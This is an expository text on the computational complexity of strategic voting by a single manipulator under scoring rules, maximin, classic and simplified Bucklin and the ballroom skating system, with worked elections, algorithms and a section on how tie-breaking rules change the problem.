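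A general scoring rule needs a list of points for each number of candidates m, and a program must be able to produce that list in polynomial time. Otherwise, even counting the votes might be slow. Hemaspaandra and Schnoor build this condition into their definitions, as do Obraztsova and colleagues. Fractional points are harmless in theory because a program can multiply them all by a common denominator, but rounding them to decimals can turn an exact tie into a win or a loss.

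Nauru's variant of Borda, for example, gives 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4 of a point to the first four places. Multiplying by 12 gives 12, 6, 4 and 3. The six other ballots then give 42 points to p, 44 to a, 43 to b and 21 to c. With the honest ballot added, p beats a by 54 to 50, because first place is worth 6 points more than second.

### Why only the place matters

Under any scoring rule, once p's place is fixed, whether a rival is safe in a given place does not depend on which rivals are above it. In the Borda example, if a is third, it finishes with 13 points whether b or c is second. So the table of safe places was complete before the manipulator placed any rival.

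Under maximin, unlike under a scoring rule, a candidate's score can depend on which candidates are ranked above it, not just on its position. In the same election with p first, a's maximin score is 2 if the manipulator votes p, b, a, c, but 3 if they vote p, c, a, b. Both ballots put a third, but b, the opponent against whom a does worst, is above a on the first and below it on the second. Since p's score is 3, the manipulator can safely put a third on the first ballot but not on the second.

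The greedy procedure works for both scoring rules and maximin when the manipulator only wants p to win. The rules differ once the manipulator also cares which successful ballot to cast. Under a scoring rule, the manipulator finds a successful ballot by assigning each rival to one of its safe places, with no two in the same place. Fast algorithms exist for such matching problems, even when some assignments are less desirable than others. Under maximin, placing one candidate high on the ballot can keep several rivals' scores from rising. Obraztsova and Elkind use this to encode set cover, the NP-hard problem of covering a collection of items with as few of the available sets as possible.

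## Maximin: rank each rival below a candidate that holds its score down

A candidate's maximin score is its smallest pairwise count, so one more vote can raise a rival's score only if it comes in the contest where the rival does worst. The manipulator can withhold that vote by ranking the rival's worst opponent above it. Whether a rival can safely take a place therefore depends on who is already above it, and the manipulator needs an order in which every dangerous rival comes after an opponent that holds its score down. A search through a small graph finds such an order or shows that none exists.

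### Worst opponents

The manipulator starts by counting the other n−1 ballots. N₀(x,y) is the number of those ballots that rank x above y, and s(x) is x's maximin score on them, which is the smallest N₀(x,y) over all opponents y. An opponent y is a *parent* of x if N₀(x,y) = s(x). Every candidate has at least one parent, and more if several opponents tie for the minimum.

In the seven-voter election, the six other ballots give these counts. Each entry is the number of ballots that rank the row's candidate above the column's.

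| | p | a | b | c | Score | Parent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| p | – | 2 | 4 | 4 | 2 | a |
| a | 4 | – | 2 | 6 | 2 | b |
| b | 2 | 4 | – | 5 | 2 | p |
| c | 2 | 0 | 1 | – | 0 | a |

The manipulator's ballot adds one to a candidate's count against each candidate ranked below it and doesn't change its other counts. Ranking p first raises all of p's counts by one, so p's score rises from s(p) to T = s(p) + 1, the highest score any ballot can give p.

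A rival x finishes with a score of s(x) or s(x) + 1. If the manipulator ranks at least one parent of x above x, then x's count against that parent stays at s(x), and so does its score. If the manipulator ranks x above all its parents, x's counts against them rise to s(x) + 1. Its counts against everyone else were already at least s(x) + 1, so its score rises by one.

Obraztsova and colleagues represent this as a directed graph with an arrow from each parent to its child. In the seven-voter election, the arrows run from p to b, from b to a, and from a to both c and p. Zuckerman, Lev and Rosenschein (2011), in *An Algorithm for the Coalitional Manipulation Problem under Maximin*, reverse the arrows and draw none from a rival that has p as a parent, because p is always first on the manipulator's ballot and so already holds that rival's score down.

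### Which rivals need a parent above them

A rival's score on the other ballots determines how carefully the manipulator must rank it. Every rival must finish with at most s(p) for p to be the unique winner, or at most s(p) + 1 for p to be a co-winner.

| Rival's score on the other ballots | Unique-winner goal | Co-winner goal |
|---|---|---|
| s(p) − 1 or less | free | free |
| s(p) | constrained | free |
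| s(p) + 1 | out of reach | constrained |
| s(p) + 2 or more | out of reach | out of reach |

The manipulator can rank a free rival anywhere below p, but must rank a constrained rival below at least one of its parents. If any rival is out of reach, no ballot achieves the goal. When a fixed order of the candidates breaks ties, the unique-winner column applies to rivals that would win a tie against p, and the co-winner column applies to the rest.

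In many elections, the table of scores is enough to tell whether the manipulator can make p win. If p is ahead of every rival on the other ballots, any ballot with p first elects p alone. The manipulator needs the graph only when p is tied with the best rival (for the unique-winner goal) or exactly one vote behind (for the co-winner goal).

### Searching the graph

1. Compute N₀, the scores and the parents from the other ballots.
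2. If any rival is out of reach, stop. No ballot works.
3. Put p first and the free rivals next, in any order.
4. Put any constrained rival that has a parent already on the ballot in the next place. Repeat this for as long as there is such a rival.
5. If the ballot is full, it achieves the goal. If some constrained rivals are left over, no ballot does.

A full ballot makes p win because p finishes with s(p) + 1 and no rival can score high enough to prevent this. The free rivals cannot do so from any position, and every constrained rival is ranked below a parent, so its score does not rise.

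The manipulator can safely rank the free rivals near the top. They gain votes there, but they are harmless in any position, and each may be the parent that some constrained rival needs.

This search is the greedy procedure with a quicker safety check. A rival x placed next, above all the unplaced candidates, would score s(x) if one of its parents is already on the ballot and s(x) + 1 otherwise. So the manipulator only has to check whether the ballot contains a parent of x.

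### Why a failed search rules out every ballot

Suppose the search stops with a set U of constrained rivals left over. Every candidate outside U is already on the ballot, so no member of U can have a parent outside U, because the manipulator could then have placed that member.

The rest of the argument is the same as for any failed run of the greedy procedure. On every ballot, the highest-ranked member of U is above all its parents, so that candidate's score rises by one. It reaches s(p) + 1 under the unique-winner goal and s(p) + 2 under the co-winner goal, which is enough to stop p from meeting the goal. Obraztsova and colleagues prove the co-winner version, and Zuckerman and colleagues prove the unique-winner version.

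The leftover set U always contains a cycle. A walk that starts at any member of U and moves repeatedly from a candidate to one of its parents stays inside U. Since U is finite, the walk must eventually revisit a candidate. No candidate is its own parent, so U has at least two members. A single constrained rival can therefore never stop the manipulator, because its parent is either p or a free rival, and both are on the ballot before it.

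The argument depends on there being only one manipulator. Xia, Conitzer and colleagues proved in *Complexity of unweighted coalitional manipulation under some common voting rules* that the problem is NP-complete with two. For one manipulator, the problem stays easy when ties are broken at random, if the manipulator cares only whether p wins. Obraztsova and colleagues solve that case with an extended search of the same graph.

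### The seven-voter election under maximin

On the six other ballots, p, a and b each score 2 and c scores 0. Ranking p first gives T = 3. For the unique-winner goal, c is free, while a and b are constrained.

The honest ballot p, a, b, c puts a above its only parent, b. That raises a's worst contest from 2 votes to 3, which ties it with p. To prevent this, the manipulator has to put b above a.

The search places p first, then c. Of the two constrained rivals, a and b, only b has a parent on the ballot, namely p, so b comes next. Since b is a parent of a, a can then go last. The resulting ballot, p, c, b, a, also wins under Borda. The final scores are 3 for p, 2 for a, 2 for b and 1 for c.

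Under Borda this was the only ballot that elected p alone. Under maximin there are four. The manipulator must rank p above b and b above a, but c can stand anywhere, even first:

- With p below a, p would stay at 2, which a has already.
- With b above p, b would rise to 3.
- With a above b, a would rise to 3.

The smallest lie is p, b, a, c, which only exchanges a and b.

Making p a co-winner is much easier here. All three rivals are free, so any ballot with p first works, including the honest one. In fact, any ballot that ranks p above a works, and half of the 24 possible ballots do that.

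A manipulator who wanted to elect c would fail under either goal, because c starts from 0 and the other three candidates are all two votes ahead.

### Two rivals that protect each other

In a second election there are three candidates and four other voters. One votes p, a, b, one votes a, b, p, and two vote b, a, p. Both a and b beat p by three votes to one, and they tie each other two to two. So s(p) = 1, while a and b each have a score of 2.

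The unique-winner goal is impossible because a and b already score 2, the most p can reach. For the co-winner goal, T = 2 and both rivals are constrained. Each rival's only parent is the other. p is not a parent of either, because both do best against p. After placing p, the search can therefore place neither a nor b. Whichever of them the manipulator ranks higher reaches 3 votes, against p's 2.

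Adding a weak fourth candidate can make manipulation possible. Suppose that c joins this election, the voters rank p, a and b in the same order as before, and the four ballots are now p, c, a, b; a, b, p, c; b, a, p, c; and b, c, a, p. The scores of p, a and b do not change. Candidate c has a score of only 1, so it is free. It is also above a on two of the four ballots, which makes it a second parent of a.

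The manipulator can now vote p, c, a, b. Because c is above a, and a is above b, neither a nor b gains a vote in the pairwise contest that sets its score, and p, a and b tie at 2. Candidate c cannot win, but ranking it above a lets p share the win.

This election is also a good test for a program, which has to keep every opponent that attains a candidate's minimum. If it stores only one worst opponent per candidate, it might record b for a, miss c, and wrongly report that the manipulator cannot succeed.

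### How much work it takes

Building the table of pairwise counts takes most of the time. For each ballot, a program can add one to the count for every pair of candidates, in the order the ballot ranks them. That takes m(m−1)/2 additions per ballot, or O(nm²) in all. An election with 1,000 voters and 20 candidates requires 190,000 additions, while a scoring rule requires reading about 20,000 ballot entries.

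The graph has m candidates and at most m(m−1) arrows, and the program follows each arrow at most once, when it places the parent at the arrow's start. So the search takes O(m²) steps, and the whole method takes O(nm²).

Once the table is ready, the general greedy procedure takes longer than the graph method. It computes up to m(m−1)/2 + 1 scores, each a minimum over m−1 contests, so it takes O(m³) steps. With many voters and few candidates, the difference is small compared with the time needed to build the table. It matters when candidates outnumber voters, as they might when software agents vote on joint plans. With ten agents and 1,000 plans, building the table takes about 5 million additions. Computing all those scores would take about 500 million comparisons, whereas the graph has at most a million arrows.

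*Fine-Grained Complexity and Algorithms for the Schulze Voting Method* (Sornat, Vassilevska Williams and Xu, 2021) studies how a program can fill in the table faster, because the Schulze method, another rule based on head-to-head contests, needs the same counts. The paper reduces the task to computing the dominance product of two square tables of numbers. For each row of the first table and each column of the second, this operation counts the positions in which the row's number is no larger than the column's. If each row of the first table lists one candidate's places on the ballots, and each column of the second does the same, the results are the pairwise counts.

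Fast matrix multiplication speeds up the dominance product. When there are about as many voters as candidates, direct counting takes on the order of m³ steps, and the reduction cuts this to about m^2.69. Sornat and colleagues consider the gain mostly theoretical because fast multiplication methods have large overheads.

They also proved the converse, that a fast way to build the table would give a fast way to compute dominance products. When they wrote, nobody had got below about m^2.5 steps for that problem in 30 years. Their result applies to computing the full table, so it may still be possible to decide a maximin manipulation without computing all of it. For the Schulze method, they showed that even testing whether a given candidate wins faces a similar barrier.

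### What the lie can change when p is already first

In the seven-voter election, the honest ballot already ranked p first, and a dishonest ballot turned a tie into a win for p. In the four-candidate election with c, a manipulator whose true ranking is p, a, b, c loses by voting honestly, because a scores 3 and p scores 2. Voting p, c, a, b instead produces a tie.

These are the only two improvements available to a voter who already ranks p first, because such a voter can never turn an outright loss into an outright win. Suppose p loses when the manipulator votes honestly. The honest ballot ranks p first, so p scores T = s(p) + 1 and some rival x scores at least T + 1. Changing one ballot changes each of x's pairwise counts by at most one, so it lowers x's score by at most one, a step that Berker and colleagues also use in their analysis of maximin. Since x still scores at least T and p cannot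 score more than T on any ballot, the best possible result is a tie.

The same reasoning shows that a rival leading p by two or more votes after the honest ballot will beat p whatever the manipulator does. So for the unique-winner goal, lying can help only if p would tie for the win under the honest ballot, and for the co-winner goal, only if p would finish exactly one vote behind.

Under Borda, the lie turned an outright loss into an outright win because it took two points away from candidate a. A maximin ballot counts for at most one vote in any pairwise contest.

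The honest ballot already gives p the highest score this voter can give it, so the lie helps only by holding down rivals' scores. *Which Voting Rules Are More Resilient to Coalitional Manipulation?* (Durand, 2026) applies the same observation to groups. Voters who prefer d to c already rank d above c, so they can't raise d's count against c by lying.

All this assumes that p is the manipulator's true favourite. A voter who gives up on a favourite to elect their second choice can gain on both sides at once. Suppose the true ranking is f, p, a, b, and the six other ballots are these:

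- two voters: p, b, a, f
- two voters: a, f, p, b
- one voter: b, a, f, p
- one voter: f, p, b, a

On these ballots p and a each score 2, while f and b each score 1. The only parent of p is f, and the only parent of a is b. The honest ballot ranks f above p, which keeps p at 2, and a above b, which raises a to 3, so a wins alone. If the voter instead casts p, f, b, a, then p rises to 3 and a stays at 2, so p wins alone and the voter gets their second choice instead of their third.

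The same distinction affects how many honest votes a lie can replace. In the seven-voter election, where p is the favourite, the lie replaces two extra copies of the honest ballot, as it did under Borda. One extra copy ties p with a at 4, and a second puts p ahead 5 to 4.

Berker and colleagues construct a much more extreme worst case, in which the voter elects their second favourite. Almost all the other voters rank the voter's favourite last, and the remaining candidates beat one another in a cycle by nearly equal margins. A single dishonest ballot gives the second favourite a slight edge in the cycle. Extra honest ballots widen several of those margins equally, so they don't help the voter until there are enough to elect the favourite.

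With m candidates and n voters, such a lie replaces roughly (m−2)n/(m−1) honest votes, so the number grows with the electorate. With four candidates and 1,001 voters, it replaces between 667 and 669 honest votes, compared with two under Borda.

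## Bucklin and simplified Bucklin: keep dangerous rivals below the deciding round

Under both Bucklin rules, as under a scoring rule, whether a rival can safely take a place on the ballot depends only on the place, whereas under maximin it depends on who is ranked above the rival. A ballot that ranks x in place j adds one to x's count in round j and every later round, however it orders the other candidates. So the manipulator only chooses the round in which each rival gains one more vote.

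### How far one ballot can move a candidate

Let M = ⌊n/2⌋ + 1 be the number of ballots needed for a majority. A candidate's own round is the first round in which it has a majority. If we list the candidate's places on all n ballots from best to worst, its own round is the M-th entry. When n is odd, this is the candidate's median place, so simplified Bucklin elects the candidates with the best median.

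The other voters' ballots fix n−1 of x's n places. With at least three voters in all, the manipulator can only move x's own round between the (M−1)th and M-th best of those n−1 places. If the manipulator ranks x between these two places, x's own round equals its place on the manipulator's ballot. If the manipulator ranks x higher than both, its own round is the better of the two, and if lower than both, it is the worse.

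In the seven-voter election M is 4, so the third and fourth entries set the limits.

| Candidate | Places on the six other ballots | Earliest own round | Latest own round |
|---|---|---|---|
| p | 1, 1, 2, 2, 4, 4 | 2 | 2 |
| a | 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3 | 2 | 2 |
| b | 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 4 | 2 | 2 |
| c | 3, 3, 3, 4, 4, 4 | 3 | 4 |

The manipulator can't change the own round of p, a or b at all.

Under simplified Bucklin, a candidate's score is the negative of its own round. Moving a candidate down the manipulator's ballot can only delay that round or leave it unchanged, so the score never rises.

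Under classic Bucklin, a candidate's score is a pair whose first number is minus its own round and whose second is its count in that round. If the manipulator moves x from place i down to place j, x's count falls by one in rounds i to j−1 and stays the same in all others, so x's own round cannot become earlier. If that round becomes later, the first number falls, which lowers the pair regardless of the second number. If it stays the same, the count in that round stays the same or falls by one. The pair therefore does not rise in either case.

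The score must compare rounds before counts, because the count alone can rise when a candidate moves down. Suppose a majority is three ballots, two of the other voters rank x in their top two, and one more ranks x third. If the manipulator ranks x second, x reaches a majority in round two with three ballots. If the manipulator ranks x third, x reaches it in round three with four ballots, which is a lower score because the round is later.

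Both scores depend only on the candidate's place and never rise when it moves down. The greedy procedure is therefore correct for both rules.

### Sorting the rivals into groups

Whether a place is safe does not depend on the candidates above it, so the manipulator can replace the step-by-step search with a few counts.

With p first on the manipulator's ballot, call p's own round the *deciding round*, r*, and let T be p's count in it, including the manipulator's vote. If r* is 1, p has a majority of first places and wins alone whatever the rest of the ballot looks like. Otherwise the manipulator needs two numbers for each rival, both taken from the other voters' ballots:

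- the *early count*, the number of ballots that rank the rival in the top r*−1 places
- the *deciding count*, the number that rank it in the top r* places

A rival's count never falls from one round to the next, so a rival with no majority in round r*−1 had none in any earlier round.

The table gives the conditions for each rule and goal. A rival that meets the last two conditions must stay out of the top r*.

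| Rule and goal | No ballot works if any rival has | Must stay out of the top r* | Must stay out of the top r*−1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplified, p alone | deciding count of M or more | deciding count M−1 | – |
| Classic, p alone | early count of M or more, or deciding count of T or more | deciding count T−1 | early count M−1 |
| Classic, p may tie | early count of M or more, or deciding count above T | deciding count T | early count M−1 |
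| Simplified, p may tie | early count of M or more | – | early count M−1 |

Under simplified Bucklin, any rival with a majority in round r* shares the win, so p wins alone only if no rival has a majority in that round. If a tie is acceptable, rivals only have to fall short of a majority before round r*. *Distance Restricted Manipulation in Voting* (2019) expresses the same idea without r*, counting p as a simplified Bucklin winner exactly when p has a majority in every round in which any rival has one.

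Under classic Bucklin, p can still win when a rival reaches a majority in the same round, provided p's count is larger. A rival with an early count of M−1 must not get the manipulator's vote before round r*, but may get it in round r* if its count there stays below p's. Obraztsova and Elkind give these safe positions for classic Bucklin when p must be the only winner.

The rest of the method is the same for all four rows.

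1. Find r* and T from p's places on the other ballots.
2. Work out the early and deciding counts of every rival. If any rival meets the condition in the first column of conditions, stop, because no ballot works.
3. Write p first, then the harmless rivals, then those that must stay out of the top r*−1, and last those that must stay out of the top r*.
4. Check whether any rival is higher than its group allows. If none is, the ballot achieves the goal. If one is, no ballot does.

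If the check in step 4 fails, no ballot works. There are only m−r* places below the top r*, and m−r*+1 below the top r*−1. The ballot from step 3 ranks the restricted rivals as low as possible, so if one of them is still too high, there are more restricted rivals than places for them.

If ties are broken by a fixed order, the "p alone" row applies to rivals that would win a tie against p, and the "p may tie" row applies to all other rivals.

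Since every classic winner is a simplified winner, success in any row of the table carries over to all the rows below it. It is therefore harder to win outright under simplified Bucklin than under classic Bucklin, but easier to tie for a win.

### How much work it takes

The manipulator first finds p's position on each of the other ballots, reading at most nm entries, and sets r* to the (M−1)th best of these positions. Reading the top r* entries of each of these ballots then gives all the early and deciding counts. Grouping the rivals takes m−1 steps, so the whole method runs in O(nm) time, as does adding up the totals under a scoring rule.

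*Complexity of Manipulation, Bribery, and Campaign Management in Bucklin and Fallback Voting* (Faliszewski, Reisch and colleagues, 2013) gives a slightly higher bound of O(nm + m²) for classic Bucklin. Its algorithm also handles several manipulators, and the bound is higher because the algorithm tabulates every candidate's count in every round. The difference matters only when candidates outnumber voters. With ten software agents choosing among 1,000 plans, the full table has a million entries, while the direct method reads at most about 18,000 ballot entries. Maximin needed about 5 million additions for the same election.

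### The seven-voter election under Bucklin

The six other ballots produce these counts.

| Candidate | Top 1 | Top 2 | Top 3 | Top 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p | 2 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| a | 2 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| b | 2 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| c | 0 | 0 | 3 | 6 |

If the manipulator ranks p first, p has three ballots in round one and five in round two, so r* = 2 and T = 5.

Under classic Bucklin, no rival already has enough support to prevent p from winning alone. Candidates a and b each have a deciding count of 4, which is T−1, so both must stay out of the top two. Candidate c can safely go second. The ballot p, c, b, a gives p five ballots in round two, a and b four each, and c one, so p wins alone. The same ballot elected p alone under Borda and maximin. The honest ballot fails because it ranks a second.

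Only the four ballots with p and c in the top two, in either order, elect p alone. The three leading candidates have two first places each, so one more ballot cannot bring anyone to four. The count therefore always ends in round two, and classic Bucklin behaves exactly like 2-approval here. If p may tie, any of the 12 ballots with p in the top two works.

Under simplified Bucklin, a, b and p all have a majority in round two without the manipulator's vote. All 24 ballots therefore lead to the same three-way tie, so the manipulator cannot change the result. If ties are broken against the manipulator, b wins.

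If two more voters cast the manipulator's honest ballot p, a, b, c, then p has five of the nine first places, a majority. So p wins alone in round one under both rules, which no single lie can achieve. Under classic Bucklin, the lie is therefore worth two extra copies of the honest ballot, the same as under Borda and maximin in this election.

### A lie that delays the count

The seven-voter election never needs the last column of the table of conditions. An election with six candidates and four other voters does:

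- a, c, p, b, d, e
- a, d, b, p, c, e
- b, e, p, a, c, d
- b, p, c, a, d, e

The manipulator's true ranking is p, a, b, c, d, e, and a majority is three of the five ballots. Of the other four ballots, one ranks p in the top two and three rank p in the top three. With p first on the manipulator's ballot, r* = 3 and T = 4.

| Rival | Early count (top 2) | Deciding count (top 3) | Safe places: simplified, alone | Classic, alone | Classic, tie | Simplified, tie |
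|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 2 | 2 | 4–6 | 3–6 | 3–6 | 3–6 |
| b | 2 | 3 | none | 4–6 | 3–6 | 3–6 |
| c | 1 | 2 | 4–6 | 2–6 | 2–6 | 2–6 |
| d | 1 | 1 | 2–6 | 2–6 | 2–6 | 2–6 |
| e | 1 | 1 | 2–6 | 2–6 | 2–6 | 2–6 |

The honest ballot ranks candidate a second. In round two, a then has three ballots and p has two, so a wins alone under both rules and the count ends there.

The manipulator can instead vote p, c, a, b, d, e, which only moves c above a and b. Nobody has a majority in round two any more. In round three, p has four ballots and a, b and c have three each, so p wins alone under classic Bucklin. Under simplified Bucklin, those four candidates tie. The ballot p, d, e, a, b, c reduces this to a tie between p and b. p can't do better, because b has a majority in round three without the manipulator's vote.

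So under classic Bucklin, a voter who already ranks p first can turn an outright loss into an outright win, which such a voter can never do under maximin. Withholding one vote from a in round two moves the decision to a later round, where p is much stronger. Extra honest ballots help p less, because each also helps a in round two. The manipulator would need four extra copies of the honest ballot, so that the honest ballots outnumber the other four and give p a majority of first places.

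### When there is nobody harmless to rank second

In some elections, the manipulator can stop any one rival from beating p, but not all of them at once. Suppose the two other voters vote a, b, p, c, d and c, d, p, a, b. A majority is two ballots out of three. If the manipulator ranks p first, p is in the top three on every ballot, so r* = 3 and T = 3. But each of the four rivals is already in the top two on one other ballot, so whichever one the manipulator ranks second reaches a majority in round two, before p does. No ballot elects p under either rule, even in a tie.

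The same shortage can occur in the deciding round itself. In one three-candidate election, the other voters vote a, b, p; b, p, a; and p, a, b. A majority is three of the four ballots. If the manipulator ranks p first, p reaches a majority in round two with exactly three ballots. Candidates a and b are each in the top two on two of the other ballots, so whichever one the manipulator ranks second ties with p. Only one rival can go last, so the manipulator can make p a joint winner but not the only winner.

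Faliszewski and colleagues compare Bucklin with fallback voting, in which voters rank only the candidates they approve of and the count otherwise proceeds as in Bucklin. If no candidate ever reaches a majority, the one with the most approvals wins. A fallback manipulator approves only p. No rival gains a vote, so if this ballot fails, every other ballot fails. In the five-candidate election, if the other two voters approve everyone, this ballot elects p in round three. A Bucklin manipulator has to put somebody in second place, which is the only reason the problem is not trivial.

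### Two rules with one name

Many papers say "Bucklin" without specifying the version, and a result for one version can be false for the other. Xia and colleagues define a candidate's Bucklin score as its own round and elect whoever has the smallest score. They mention the tie-break by count but leave it out for simplicity, so their rule is the simplified one. Faliszewski and colleagues also define the score as a round, but they choose among the tied candidates by count, which makes their rule the classic one. Obraztsova and Elkind define the score as the candidate's count in the winning round, and their rule is also classic.

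The phrase "Bucklin score" therefore doesn't show which rule a paper uses. If the definition has no step for deciding between two candidates who reach a majority in the same round, the rule is simplified Bucklin. If the definition is missing or unclear, the proofs may help. Dey and colleagues, in their work on detecting manipulators after an election, write "Bucklin" but compare only the rounds in which candidates reach a majority, which fits the simplified rule.

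The seven-voter election is a quick test of which Bucklin rule a program uses. With the ballot p, c, b, a added, a program using the classic rule returns p as the only winner, and one using the simplified rule returns p, a and b. Run with a single manipulator, the algorithm of Xia and colleagues correctly finds that p cannot win alone in this election under the simplified rule. A manipulator in a classic Bucklin election who relied on that result would miss the chance to make p the only winner.

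### The skating system

Ballroom dancing uses a close relative of Bucklin. In the final of a competition, each judge ranks all the couples, usually no more than six, separately for every dance. Horn, Nüsken and colleagues (2025), in *Skating System Unveiled*, formalised the rule that picks the winner of a single dance as a voting rule. It proceeds as follows:

1. Find the winning round and keep the couples with the highest count in it, exactly as in classic Bucklin.
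2. If several couples remain, add up each one's places on the ballots that count towards it so far, and keep the couples with the lowest sum.
3. If several still remain, go to the next round with only those couples, and compare their counts and then their sums again.
4. Couples who are still level after the last round share the win.

In one of their examples, five judges rank six couples, and the winner is a couple that no judge put first. Three judges put it second, which gives it a majority in round two. A couple that two judges put first comes last, because the other three put it sixth.

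Horn and colleagues proved that every skating winner is also a classic Bucklin winner, and that a candidate who wins alone under classic Bucklin also wins alone under the skating system. So any ballot that elects p alone under classic Bucklin also does so under the skating system. Sometimes the manipulator doesn't need to lie. In the seven-voter election, the honest ballot leaves p and a tied in round two with five ballots each. The places p holds on its five ballots add up to 7, and a's add up to 8, so p wins alone.

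Their main result on manipulation is that it is NP-complete to decide whether a group of voters whose ballots have different weights can make p the only winner, even with four candidates. They extend a proof by Faliszewski and colleagues for classic Bucklin. In that proof, every manipulator has to rank one of two dangerous rivals second, and each rival can take at most half of the group's total weight without stopping p. The group can therefore elect p exactly when its weights can be split into two parts with equal sums, and deciding whether such a split exists is a standard NP-complete problem.

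The opposite task, preventing a given candidate from winning alone, takes polynomial time under both rules. Under Bucklin, the group can put the unwanted candidate last on all its ballots and try each other candidate in first place. The order in between doesn't matter, so there are m−1 cases to check.

Horn and colleagues leave open how hard it is to elect p when all ballots have equal weight, both for a group and for a single manipulator. The greedy procedure settles the case of the single manipulator. A candidate's skating score is a list: minus its own round, its count in that round, minus the sum of its places so far, then its count and minus its sum in the next round, and so on. The first entry in which two candidates differ decides between them. The whole list depends only on the candidate's place on the manipulator's ballot, so it remains to check what happens when the manipulator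 moves x down from place i to place j. If x's own round becomes later, the score falls at the first entry. If the own round stays at some round r, there are three possibilities:

- If r is at least j, the count in round r is unchanged, but the sum of places is larger, so the score falls.
- If r is at least i but less than j, x loses a ballot in round r, so the score falls.
- If r is less than i, nothing changes until round i, where x has one ballot fewer, so the score falls.

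Moving a candidate down the ballot always lowers its score, so the skating system meets both conditions for the greedy procedure. One voter can therefore find a winning ballot, or establish that there is none, in polynomial time.

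## How the tie-breaking rule changes the problem

So far the manipulator has known whether a tie would go for or against p. Many organisations instead choose the winner by lot. Others pick one of the submitted ballots at random and elect whichever tied candidate ranks highest on it. Under these methods the manipulator may have to choose which tie to aim for, and for some voting rules finding the best choice is NP-complete.

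### A fixed order of the candidates

In the easiest case, the tied candidate who comes first in a fixed order wins. As before, the greedy procedure keeps the rivals that come before p in that order strictly below p's score T, and lets the rest score at most T.

When p is in the middle of the tie-breaking order, the order can decide whether manipulation is possible. Suppose the other two voters in a Borda election vote a, p, b, c and b, c, a, p. Ranking p first gives it a final score of T = 5. Candidates a and b already have four points each, so whichever of them the manipulator ranks higher reaches at least five. If the tie-breaking order is a, b, p, c, then a and b must both stay below five, so no ballot works. If it is a, p, b, c, the ballot p, c, b, a leaves p and b tied on five points and a on four, and p wins the tie.

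### A draw among the tied candidates

If each tied candidate instead has the same chance of winning, the manipulator's ranking alone no longer always determines which result is better for them. Suppose they prefer a to b to c, and a dishonest ballot would replace a certain win for b with a tie between a and c. Obraztsova and colleagues point out that this ballot helps a voter who cares mainly about electing a, but hurts one who would be nearly as happy with b as with a.

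The manipulator has a utility u(x) for each candidate x, a number that measures how much the manipulator values x winning. The value of a tied set S is its average utility, u(S) = (1/|S|) Σ u(x), summed over the candidates x in S. If a, b and c have utilities of 10, 9 and 0, a tie between a and c is worth 5, so the manipulator prefers b. If b's utility is only 1, the manipulator prefers the tie. Using the average assumes that the manipulator is risk-neutral.

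When ties are broken at random, the manipulator looks for the ballot with the highest expected utility. Trying to elect p is the special case where u(p) = 1 and every other candidate has utility 0, so the expected utility is p's chance of winning. That chance is 1 when p wins alone and at least 1/m when p is one of the winners. A method that maximises it therefore solves both the unique-winner and co-winner problems, so random tie-breaking never makes manipulation easier than either of them.

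### Scoring rules: the lowest winning total, then swaps

When a random draw breaks ties, the manipulator can find the best ballot under any scoring rule in polynomial time. The method of Obraztsova and colleagues starts from the lowest total that any candidate can win with. As before, s(x) is candidate x's total from the other ballots.

1. Sort all the candidates, including the favourite, from the smallest total to the largest. Among equal totals, put the candidate with the higher utility first. Let T₀ be the winning total if the manipulator casts this sorted ballot.
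2. Find the best outright win above T₀. Candidate x can win alone with more than T₀ points exactly when s(x) + α₁ > T₀, and the manipulator achieves this by exchanging x with the first candidate on the sorted ballot.
3. Find the best result at T₀. Start with the candidates who finish on T₀ under the sorted ballot, and consider the others in order of decreasing utility. If the next candidate x is worth no more than the average of the tied set, stop. Otherwise x needs T₀ − s(x) points to join the tie. If a candidate outside the tied set is in a place worth exactly that much, exchange the two. If not, leave x out.
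4. Cast the better of the ballots from steps 2 and 3.

No ballot has a winning total below T₀. Suppose the candidate in place i of the sorted ballot finishes with T₀ points. The sorted ballot has m−i+1 candidates from place i down, but there are only m−i places below place i, so every ballot puts at least one of these candidates in place i or higher. That candidate earns at least αᵢ points and finishes with at least T₀.

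The method ignores ties above T₀ because an outright win is always at least as good. Suppose the manipulator's favourite among the tied candidates got αⱼ points from the manipulator's ballot. Swapping that candidate with the one in place j on the sorted ballot gives it the same total, which is above T₀, while every other candidate gets at most T₀. The favourite then wins alone, and the manipulator values it at least as much as the average of the tied candidates.

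When the winning total is exactly T₀, the sorted ballot produces the smallest possible tie. Any other ballot with this winning total has at least as many tied candidates from each group with equal starting totals, and the sorted ballot ties the highest-utility members of each group. The manipulator can therefore improve the average utility only by adding candidates to the tie. If step 3 leaves out a candidate because no suitable place is free, the tied candidates in the suitable places have the same starting total and at least as much utility, so swapping one of them for the omitted candidate would not help.

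The manipulator's best ballot can depend on their utilities, as in the following 2-approval election. The other two voters vote c, p, a, b and c, a, p, b, so c has two approvals, p and a have one each, and b has none. The manipulator's true ranking is p, a, b, c, with utilities of 10 for p, either 6 or 4 for a, 1 for b and 0 for c.

| Ballot | Tied candidates | Expected utility if u(a) = 6 | Expected utility if u(a) = 4 |
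|---|---|---|---|
| p, a, b, c (honest) | p, a, c | 5.33 | 4.67 |
| p, b, a, c | p, c | 5 | 5 |
| a, b, p, c | a, c | 3 | 2 |

The sorted ballot is b, p, a, c, which ties p and c at T₀ = 2. Their average value is 5. Only c can get more than two approvals. If a is worth 6, adding it to the tie raises the average, so the method swaps a and b and approves both a and p, as the honest ballot does. If a is worth 4, the method stops and leaves b approved. Two voters with the same ranking, facing the same ballots, should therefore vote differently, and only the one who values a at 4 should vote dishonestly.

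Ties like this are less useful under Borda, where first place earns more points than any other. A candidate that reaches T₀ from a lower place would pass T₀ and win outright if the manipulator ranked it first. So a tie can be better for the manipulator than every outright win only when the candidate ranked first can do no better than tie. In a five-candidate Borda example by Obraztsova, the manipulator values its favourite at 7, but that candidate has too few points to win. The best tie is worth 2.5 to the manipulator, less than the 4 from an outright win for its second favourite.

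The approach also extends to elections that fill several seats, where a random draw breaks ties for the last seats. Obraztsova and colleagues give polynomial-time algorithms for k-approval with any number of seats, and for every scoring rule if the number of seats is fixed.

### Bucklin: try every round in which the count could end

Both versions of Bucklin also remain easy to manipulate when ties are broken by a random draw. Obraztsova proves this by considering each round in which the manipulator could make the count end.

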